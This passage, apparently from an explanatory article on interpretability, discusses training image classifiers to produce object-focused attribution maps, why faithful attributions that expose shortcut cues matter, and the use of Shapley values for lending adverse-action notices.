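
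Two of their training methods acted on the plain gradient. One penalised attribution scores outside the clothing, and the other aligned the map with the clothing's outline. On average, these methods raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Showing the network images with everything except the clothing masked out raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. The improvement in the maps carried over to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but less reliably to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

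Dembinsky and colleagues explain this by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. If a developer trained a network to produce gradient maps that stay on the object, such maps are therefore poor evidence that the model is sound. For a ResNet-18 with a strong corner cue, combining all the training methods made the network more accurate on random cues and moved the maps towards the clothing. But the maps' faithfulness scores fell, which suggests that the maps had shifted more than the network's behaviour had.

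### Faithful attributions that people find hard to use

The same experiment gives a good reason to rank methods by faithfulness anyway. Before any guidance, some networks relied heavily on the coloured square, and attributions that highlighted the square scored well on faithfulness. These attributions seem wrong to someone who expects the network to use the clothing, but they are the ones that reveal the fault. Choosing attributions by how sensible they look would therefore tend to discard the most useful ones.

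Faithful attributions can also be useful when nobody looks at the individual maps. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark in one corner of its X-rays can add up the absolute scores in that corner over thousands of images. Noise that makes one heatmap unreadable matters much less in the total. Colin and colleagues measured what people learn from viewing maps, so a poor result in their study does not rule out such uses.

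Audits and legal notices have their own requirements. Lenders in the United States must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that these reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's output, not just be persuasive. They examine a bank's proposed procedure, which chooses the reasons using a version of the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. This value measures how much each feature contributed to the output, which fits the purpose of the notice. A top rank for measuring sensitivity is therefore no reason to use gradients for these notices.

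For debugging, the defence is strongest when the developer already suspects a particular cue, but the developer can then often test for it directly. Dembinsky and colleagues showed their networks only the clothing or only the false cue and measured accuracy on each, which revealed what the networks relied on without any attribution. Attributions would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of, but Adebayo and colleagues found them least effective for this.
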